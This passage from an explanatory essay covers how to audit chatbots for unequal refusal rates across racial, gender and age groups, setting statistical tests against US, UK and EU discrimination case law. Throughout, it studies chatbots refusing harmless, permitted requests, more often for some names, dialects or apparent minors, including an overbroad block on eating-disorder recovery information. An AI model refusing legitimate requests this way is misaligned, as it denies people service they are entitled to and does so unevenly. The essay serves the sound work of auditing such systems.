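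Random variation between runs creates the same kind of noise. If a system refuses a borderline request 30% of the time whoever asks, two runs will have different outcomes 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) repeated identical requests to alter a photograph five times each with a GPT model and Google's Gemini. The GPT model sometimes refused and sometimes complied with the same request, while Gemini was more consistent. One refusal for "Mohammed" and one answer for "Oliver" are therefore almost no evidence of unequal treatment.

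Some researchers, including Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, avoid this noise by setting the model to always choose its most likely next word. But this can exaggerate or hide a cue's effect. Roughly, a rise in the probability of refusal from 45% to 55% would look like a change from never refusing to always refusing, and a rise from 10% to 40% would not appear at all. If a product's answers vary in normal use, the auditor should test it with that variation and send each request several times.

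If an auditor uses only "Mohammed" and "Oliver", the result could reflect something peculiar to either name, however many runs the auditor does. A better test uses many names for each group and measures how much refusal rates vary within a group. For example, the auditor can randomly split group A's names into two halves, compare their refusal rates, and repeat this many times. If the gap between groups A and B is no larger than these differences, it is weak evidence that group affects refusals. Li and colleagues did something similar on a small scale with their repeated sets of Black and white personas.

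### Can an experiment change someone's race?

Some critics, including Issa Kohler-Hausmann, a scholar of law and sociology, and the philosopher Lily Hu, reject the idea behind these experiments. They argue that an experimenter cannot switch a person's race or sex while leaving the rest of the person unchanged. In their view, a racial category is made up partly of social facts, such as where people live, how institutions have treated them, and what others take their speech or names to mean. If so, it is unclear what it means to imagine "the same person, but white", because some of what is held constant is part of being Black in that person's society.

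If a user mentions having attended a historically Black college, an auditor creating a white counterpart could keep the college, replace it with a mostly white one of similar standing, or leave it out. Each choice gives a different experiment, and the auditor cannot determine from the data which is right. The auditor has to decide which details count as part of the user's race and which are separate facts about the user. According to the critics, this decision is already a judgement about what would be unfair. If so, the test's result depends on that judgement and cannot replace it.

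Defenders of the experiments can reply that the auditor only has to change a name, a sentence or a dialect, not a person's race, and that these changes are easy to make and to describe exactly. A chatbot usually receives only text and account data about a user, so the auditor can control much of its input. If a system refuses more requests when the name is "Lakisha", that is a fact about the system under any theory of what race is, and it matters to people with that name.

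This reply works for the claim that the name affects refusals, but it is less convincing for the claim that race does, because names carry other information. Tonneau and colleagues point out that names also suggest social class, a problem long recognized in studies of job applications. They conclude that apparent race and gender effects are better understood as responses to particular signals. Yang and colleagues make a similar point about edits in general: researchers can control exactly how the text changes, but not how the model's interpretation of it changes.

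An auditor might respond by choosing Black and white names that suggest the same social class. Someone who thinks of race as a separate trait would consider this a better experiment because it removes a confounder. On Kohler-Hausmann and Hu's view, it might remove part of what the auditor was trying to study, if associating Black names with poverty is one of the ways people treat others as Black. Both sides could accept the measured effect of each set of names and still disagree about which set measures racial discrimination.

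## From a statistical gap to a finding of disparate treatment

An auditor needs five premises, each supported by different evidence, to call a gap in refusal rates disparate treatment.

| Premise | Evidence that can support it |
|---|---|
| 1. The system refused group B more often than group A. | Counts of refusals, with accurate labels |
| 2. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap. | A pooled chi-squared test, if the requests are independent |
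| 3. The two groups' requests were comparable. | A stratified test with good labels, or identical prompts |
| 4. The system responded to the user's group or to a stand-in for it. | A counterfactual prompt test, or records of how the system works |
| 5. No accepted reason justifies the difference. | Legal and factual argument, which no statistical test can replace |

The pooled test can support only the first two premises. In the worked table, the evidence for those two is about as strong as statistical evidence can be, but the third is false because group B sent three times as many sensitive requests.

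A stratified test supports the third premise and makes the fourth more plausible. A counterfactual prompt test establishes the third premise by design and gives direct evidence for the fourth, at least for the cues it uses.

An auditor can also establish disparate treatment when there is no pooled gap. In the example where the system refused 7.4% of each group's requests overall, it refused group B more often on both ordinary and sensitive requests. In such a case, the first two premises would have to be about similar requests instead of the whole log.

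### How US courts have used statistics

American courts have long judged arguments that infer disparate treatment from statistical gaps. In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a claim that a trucking company had kept Black and Spanish-surnamed workers out of its long-distance driving jobs. The government sued under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans employment discrimination. The Court called proof of a discriminatory motive "critical" to disparate treatment, but added that courts can sometimes infer the motive from differences in treatment.

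The government also had to show that discrimination was the company's "standard operating procedure", since a few isolated acts would not be enough. Black workers made up 5% of the company's employees but only 8 of its 1,828 long-distance drivers (0.4%). The Court rejected the company's argument that statistics alone can never prove a pattern of discrimination, but noted that the government had other evidence too. Witnesses described over 40 specific instances of discrimination, including one in which a personnel officer told a dockworker that being Chicano was a strike against him.

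In a refusal audit, the closest equivalent to those witnesses would be a set of real requests that the system refused but regularly answers when the auditor resends them under another name.

A few weeks later, the U.S. Supreme Court dealt with the third premise in *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977). A school district near St. Louis had hired 405 teachers over two years, of whom 15 (3.7%) were Black. The parties disagreed about whether to compare this share with the share of Black teachers in the city and county together or in the county alone.

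| Comparison pool | Black share of teachers | Expected among 405 hires | Distance from the actual 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| City and county | 15.4% | 62 | More than six standard deviations |
| County alone | 5.7% | 23 | Less than two standard deviations |

The standard deviation here measures how far the number of Black hires would typically vary by chance. Chance is a credible explanation with only one of the two pools, and the Court sent the case back for the trial court to choose between them. Justice Stevens, dissenting, thought the government had already won. His law clerk had calculated that even with the lower figure, so large a shortfall had only about a 5% likelihood of arising by chance, and Stevens argued that this could hardly help the school district's defence.

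The Court also observed that a comparison with the general population proves little when a job needs special qualifications, and that data on actual applicants would be "very relevant". In an opinion published with the U.S. Supreme Court's *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), Justice White had reservations about the "relative neglect" of such data. A chatbot's log is better in this respect than the records in *Hazelwood* because it contains every request, the equivalent of every job application. But the auditor still has to work out which requests were "qualified", meaning the system should have fulfilled them.

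### Two or three standard deviations

Many accounts of statistical evidence in court cite a rule of thumb from *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), in which the U.S. Supreme Court examined how a Texas county chose its grand jurors. Mexican-Americans made up 79.1% of the population, so random selection would be expected to produce about 688 Mexican-Americans among the 870 people summoned over 11 years. The actual number was 339, 29 standard deviations lower. In large samples, the Court wrote, a difference of more than "two or three standard deviations" would make a social scientist doubt that the selection was random.

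The residual of about 11 in the worked table is also measured in standard deviations, so a lawyer could truthfully describe that gap as several times larger than the *Castaneda* rule requires, even though the system treated the groups alike.

In *Castaneda*, the Court considered more than the size of the disparity. The jury commissioners had wide discretion and could recognize Spanish surnames, so they could have discriminated. Once the defendant had shown a large disparity, the State had to explain it, but it never called the commissioners to testify. The Court reasoned that if chance can't explain a disparity and nobody offers another explanation, one must conclude that race or something related to it played a part.

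This moves the argument from the second premise to the fourth by requiring the other side to disprove the alternatives. In his dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Castaneda v. Partida*, Chief Justice Burger objected that the comparison should have used people eligible to serve, not the whole population. The majority also tried one narrower pool, adults with at least some schooling, 65% of whom were Mexican-American. The probability of the result by chance was still below 1 in 10⁵⁰, though the majority did not rely on this figure.

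The same inference is much riskier for refusals because chatbot users choose what to ask, whereas people don't choose how they get onto a list of potential jurors. An auditor who applied the rule of two or three standard deviations without the rest of the reasoning would find discrimination in almost any large log.

Small samples cause the opposite problem. In the Fourth Circuit's *Moultrie v. Martin* (1982), another jury case, the figures for a single year covered too few people to support "even a marginal inference" of discrimination, so the judges considered seven years of data together.

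A group's refusal rate provides little evidence about whether a chatbot treated a particular user unequally, so an individual complaint needs other evidence. Under a test that *Hazelwood* summarizes, a rejected job applicant first shows that they belong to a racial minority, were qualified, and were rejected, and that the employer kept looking for people with similar qualifications. The employer then has to give a legitimate reason for the rejection. By analogy, a chatbot user could show that the system refused their harmless request and answered the same request from others.

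### Disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

A pooled gap is much closer to proof of disparate impact than of disparate treatment, because the claimant does not have to show a motive or, in most cases, that the system responded to the user's group. The doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the diploma-requirement case, and under *Teamsters* an employer can defend a practice by showing business necessity. The first, second and fifth premises still matter. In employment cases, the claimant usually also has to identify the practice that caused the gap. For a chatbot, that would mean tracing the gap to the model, a filter or an account rule.

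American agencies have long used the four-fifths rule, which appears in the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, as a quick check for disparate impact in hiring. Agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate as evidence of adverse impact. For example, an employer who hires 40% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants has a ratio of 0.75, below the 0.8 threshold.

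The rule does not account for sample size. With only 20 applicants of each sex, those rates would mean hiring eight men and six women, and the chi-squared test would give a p-value of about 0.5. In the million-request audit, by contrast, the gap was significant but the ratio was close to 1. The Guidelines are meant to handle both cases by allowing for small numbers and by recognizing gaps smaller than the rule's threshold if they are significant in "both statistical and practical terms".

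Courts disagree about whether practical significance is a separate requirement. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), a federal appeals court considered a hair drug test for police officers. About 1.3% of Black officers' tests were positive, compared with 0.3% of white officers'. The city argued that the difference was too small to matter because almost everyone passed. The court held that the officers did not have to prove practical significance to make their initial case, partly because it found the term too vague to apply consistently. The city could still try to justify the test.

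Treating any statistically significant gap as enough avoids arguments over what counts as a large gap, but a company with a billion requests would then have to justify almost every rule it has.

### Why refusals and answers give different ratios

The Boston case also shows that the size of a ratio depends on which outcome it compares. Black officers failed the test more than four times as often as white officers, but the ratio of pass rates was about 0.99. The worked table shows the same pattern, with a ratio of 1.95 for refusals and 0.96 for answers. The groups differ by 3.6 percentage points on both outcomes, a gap almost as large as group A's refusal rate of 3.8% but small compared with its answer rate of 96.2%.

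If a is the lower refusal rate, a system fails the four-fifths rule on answers only when the other group's refusal rate is higher than:

0.2 + 0.8 × a

When the four-fifths rule is applied to answers and group A's refusal rate is 3.8%, a system fails only if group B's refusal rate exceeds about 23%, six times as high. A system that refuses fewer than 20% of every group's requests cannot fail. Most products refuse only a small share of ordinary requests, so this version of the rule is close to useless for auditing them.

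The ratio for the rarer outcome makes the gap look larger, so when refusals are common, the ratio of answers shows a larger gap than the ratio of refusals. Suppose a system refuses 90% of one group's cybersecurity requests and 95% of another's. The ratio of refusals is 1.06, but the second group has its requests answered half as often (5% compared with 10%), so the ratio of answers is 0.5.

In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), which the Open Casebook reproduces, four times as many Black as white candidates had failed a written test for police recruits. A failure ratio of four could mean pass rates of 96% for Black candidates and 99% for white candidates, or of 20% and 80%, and most people would regard those as very different situations.

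The four-fifths rule was designed for hiring, where the rare outcome, being selected, is also the one people want. In a chatbot audit, the rare outcome is usually refusal. The refusal ratio is therefore the better measure of how unevenly mistaken refusals affect the groups, while the answer ratio measures how much less service one group gets overall. The odds ratio avoids the conflict between these ratios because its values for refusals (about 2.02) and answers (about 0.49) are reciprocals. But it doesn't show whether the gap is large enough to matter.

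### New York's audit law and the burden of proof

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in 2023, requires employers who use automated tools for hiring or promotion to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) uses the law to illustrate how hard it is to turn an audit requirement into a definite test.

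The auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, then divides each rate by the highest group's rate to get an "impact ratio". The law sets no minimum ratio. If a city copied this rule for chatbots and counted an answer as a selection, the system in the worked table would have an impact ratio of 0.96, and few readers would notice that one group received nearly twice as many refusals.

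The auditor must use records of the tool's actual use, and may use constructed cases only if there are too few records. That may be sensible for measuring disparate impact, but constructed cases are usually better evidence of disparate treatment. The auditor also may not guess anyone's race or sex. This avoids the errors of guessing from names but leaves out everyone who didn't state their group.

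The rules call for enough data to be "statistically significant" but don't state the null hypothesis. Cen and Alur point out that if the null hypothesis is that the tool is fair, and the tool is in fact fair, it makes no sense to keep collecting data until the result is significant.

One proposal is to treat the null hypothesis as a legal presumption. If the company is presumed compliant, the auditor has to prove that the gap exceeds the tolerance, as in Tang and colleagues' test. If the company is presumed non-compliant, it has to prove that the gap is within the tolerance, as in Huang and Hooker's equivalence test.

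With a tolerance of one percentage point, we cannot reject either presumption using the data from the audit with 500 requests per group. The system would therefore count as compliant only if the law presumed compliance.

Presuming compliance also gives a company a reason to hand over as few records as it can, since a small sample will rarely prove a violation. Cen and Alur argue that Local Law 144 gives employers this incentive if auditors presume compliance. Reversing the presumption would encourage companies to share more data, but companies with few users might never have enough to clear themselves.

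Courts can divide the burden of proof between the parties, as in *Castaneda*, where the defendant had to show a large disparity before the State had to explain it. A reasonable rule for refusals would require the claimant to show a gap in refusal rates between similar requests, which is possible with ordinary access to the product. The company would then have to explain the gap, since only it has the full logs, filter rules and training records.

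### What "because of" means for a model

A court can ask why a personnel officer rejected an applicant, but a chatbot's refusal may come from patterns in its training data that nobody chose or knew about.

On one reading, "because of" refers to the purposes of people at the company. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case about a hiring preference for veterans, the Supreme Court held that officials must have acted "because of" the harm to women, not merely "in spite of" it. On this reading, a company could know that its chatbot refused one group more often and release it anyway without intending the difference.

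On another reading, disparate treatment requires only that the person's group made a difference. *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), an employment case, describes this test as changing one thing at a time and checking whether the outcome changes. A counterfactual prompt test works the same way but changes a name or a sentence instead of a person's race or sex. It can show that the name or sentence caused the refusal, but an American claimant may still have to connect this to an intention the company is responsible for.

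In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a case about hiring software, a federal judge in California let a job applicant's disparate impact claim proceed but dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination, because the applicant had not plausibly alleged that the company meant its tools to discriminate.

British courts are less concerned with motive. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council let people of pensionable age, then 60 for women and 65 for men, swim free. A 61-year-old man had to pay while his wife, also 61, did not. The House of Lords held that this was direct sex discrimination, even though the council only wanted to help pensioners, because pensionable age itself differed by sex. A chatbot that responds to dialect is a harder case because dialect matches race only loosely. A British court might therefore treat its refusals as indirect discrimination, the British and European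 counterpart of disparate impact.

Cen and Alur acknowledge that querying a system cannot reveal its developers' intentions. To establish intent, an investigator would need training instructions, filter rules, and records of what the company knew about the gap and what it did next. The chatbot's own explanation of a refusal is poor evidence, because it is also generated text and may not describe what caused the refusal. A company's assurance that it told the model to ignore race isn't conclusive either. The Court in *Castaneda* similarly noted that a jury commissioner's simple denial that race played a part would not be enough.

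### Which laws cover a chatbot's refusals

Most of the American cases above concern jobs or juries, while a chatbot provides a service. No single federal law bans discrimination in all services. Title II of the Civil Rights Act covers places such as hotels, restaurants and theatres, and it is doubtful that it applies to purely online services. Section 1981, which dates from 1866, bans racial discrimination in making contracts. These could include a chatbot subscription, but the claimant has to prove intent and show that the outcome would have been different but for their race. Title VI bans discrimination by race or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, so it could apply to a chatbot run by a public hospital or a school. Some state laws are broader, such as California's Unruh Act, which covers businesses of every kind but generally requires intentional discrimination.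 How these laws apply to a chatbot's refusals is largely untested.

Federal agencies have also abandoned much of their work on disparate impact. In April 2025, President Trump ordered them to give it low priority (JURIST, *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies*, 2026). The Transportation Department rescinded its rule in June 2026 (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026). The Education Department followed in July and now treats a policy that disproportionately harms one group of students as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional (Ma, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). The health department has done the same for Title VI in a final rule (KFF, *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination*, 2026). These changes matter because only the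 agencies have been able to enforce disparate impact rules under Title VI since a 2001 Supreme Court decision.

The most important change for chatbots may be at the Federal Trade Commission, which polices consumer products. The Commission gave up disparate impact cases in August 2026 (Appel, *FTC pares back disparate impact*, 2026). It argued that such cases exceed its authority and effectively force companies to make decisions based on race (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*).

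The four-fifths rule is also losing official support. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, had adopted an unconstitutional reading of the law, including in the Uniform Guidelines. The EEOC then withdrew two other nearly 40-year-old documents, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). It has also sent the White House a proposal to rescind its decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

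The Justice Department's opinion leaves a role for statistics. *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional* (Religion Clause, 2026) quotes a passage that describes disparate impact as a way to "smoke out intentional discrimination", with liability only when the effects strongly suggest intent. Under that standard, a pooled gap in refusal rates would be of little use by itself, and evidence from similar requests would matter much more.

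The opinion does not amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims, as National Law Review notes in *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). An employer could therefore satisfy the federal government and still lose a private lawsuit.

British law applies more easily to chatbots. The Equality Act 2010 covers services to the public, whether or not users pay, and bans both direct and indirect discrimination. EU directives on race and sex also ban both kinds in services. A free chatbot may be a harder case under them, because EU law generally defines services as normally provided for payment. National laws in member states often go further.

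| | US federal law | EU directives | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Depends on the statute | Race and sex | Most protected characteristics |
| Motive needed for disparate treatment | Generally yes | No | No |
| Claims based on effects alone | Few routes for consumer services | Yes, unless the provider can justify the rule | Yes, unless the provider can justify the rule |

In Britain and the EU, the burden of proof shifts to the service provider once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination. A statistical gap alone may not be enough to shift it in a claim of direct discrimination. In *Madarassy v Nomura* (2007), the English Court of Appeal held that a difference in status and a difference in treatment show only that discrimination is possible. An auditor with a significant pooled test is in almost exactly the same position.

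A statistical gap can be much more useful in a claim of indirect discrimination. *Essop v Home Office* (2017) concerned a civil service exam that ethnic minority candidates passed at about 40% of the rate of white candidates. Nobody knew why, and the probability of such a gap arising by chance was about one in a thousand. The UK Supreme Court held that the claimants did not have to explain the gap. The employer could still justify the exam, or show that a particular candidate had failed for an unrelated reason, such as not turning up. If a British court took the same approach to refusals, it could require a company to justify a filter without first finding out why the filter affected one group more.

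### Different treatment by age

Companies that use age-based safeguards openly treat one group differently. OpenAI, for example, sets stricter limits for ChatGPT users it believes to be under 18. The first four premises are not in doubt here, so the only dispute is about the fifth, whether the difference is justified.

There is a strong argument that some unequal treatment of minors is justified. Children are on average more vulnerable than adults to certain kinds of content, and many laws already treat them differently. But a safeguard can be too broad. Concern for young people's safety would not obviously justify refusing to give a 16-year-old basic information about recovering from an eating disorder.

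The law gives minors few grounds for an age discrimination claim. Britain's rules on age discrimination in services protect only people aged 18 and over, and the EU directives on services do not cover age. The main US federal law on age discrimination outside employment applies only to programmes that receive federal money. If a chatbot wrongly treated an adult in Britain as a child, the adult might have a claim. But direct age discrimination, unlike direct race discrimination, is lawful if it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. A court would probably consider how often the system makes this mistake and how easily an adult can correct it.

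The mistakes could also fall unevenly on other groups. Suppose the system wrongly classed 2% of adults in ethnic group A and 6% of adults in ethnic group B as minors, because group B's members tend to have newer accounts. With 10,000 adults in each group, the chi-squared statistic would be about 208. The age rule would then restrict three times as many adults in group B as in group A, and the company would have to justify that separately. Letting adults prove their age with an identity document would help less if group B's members were also less likely to have one.
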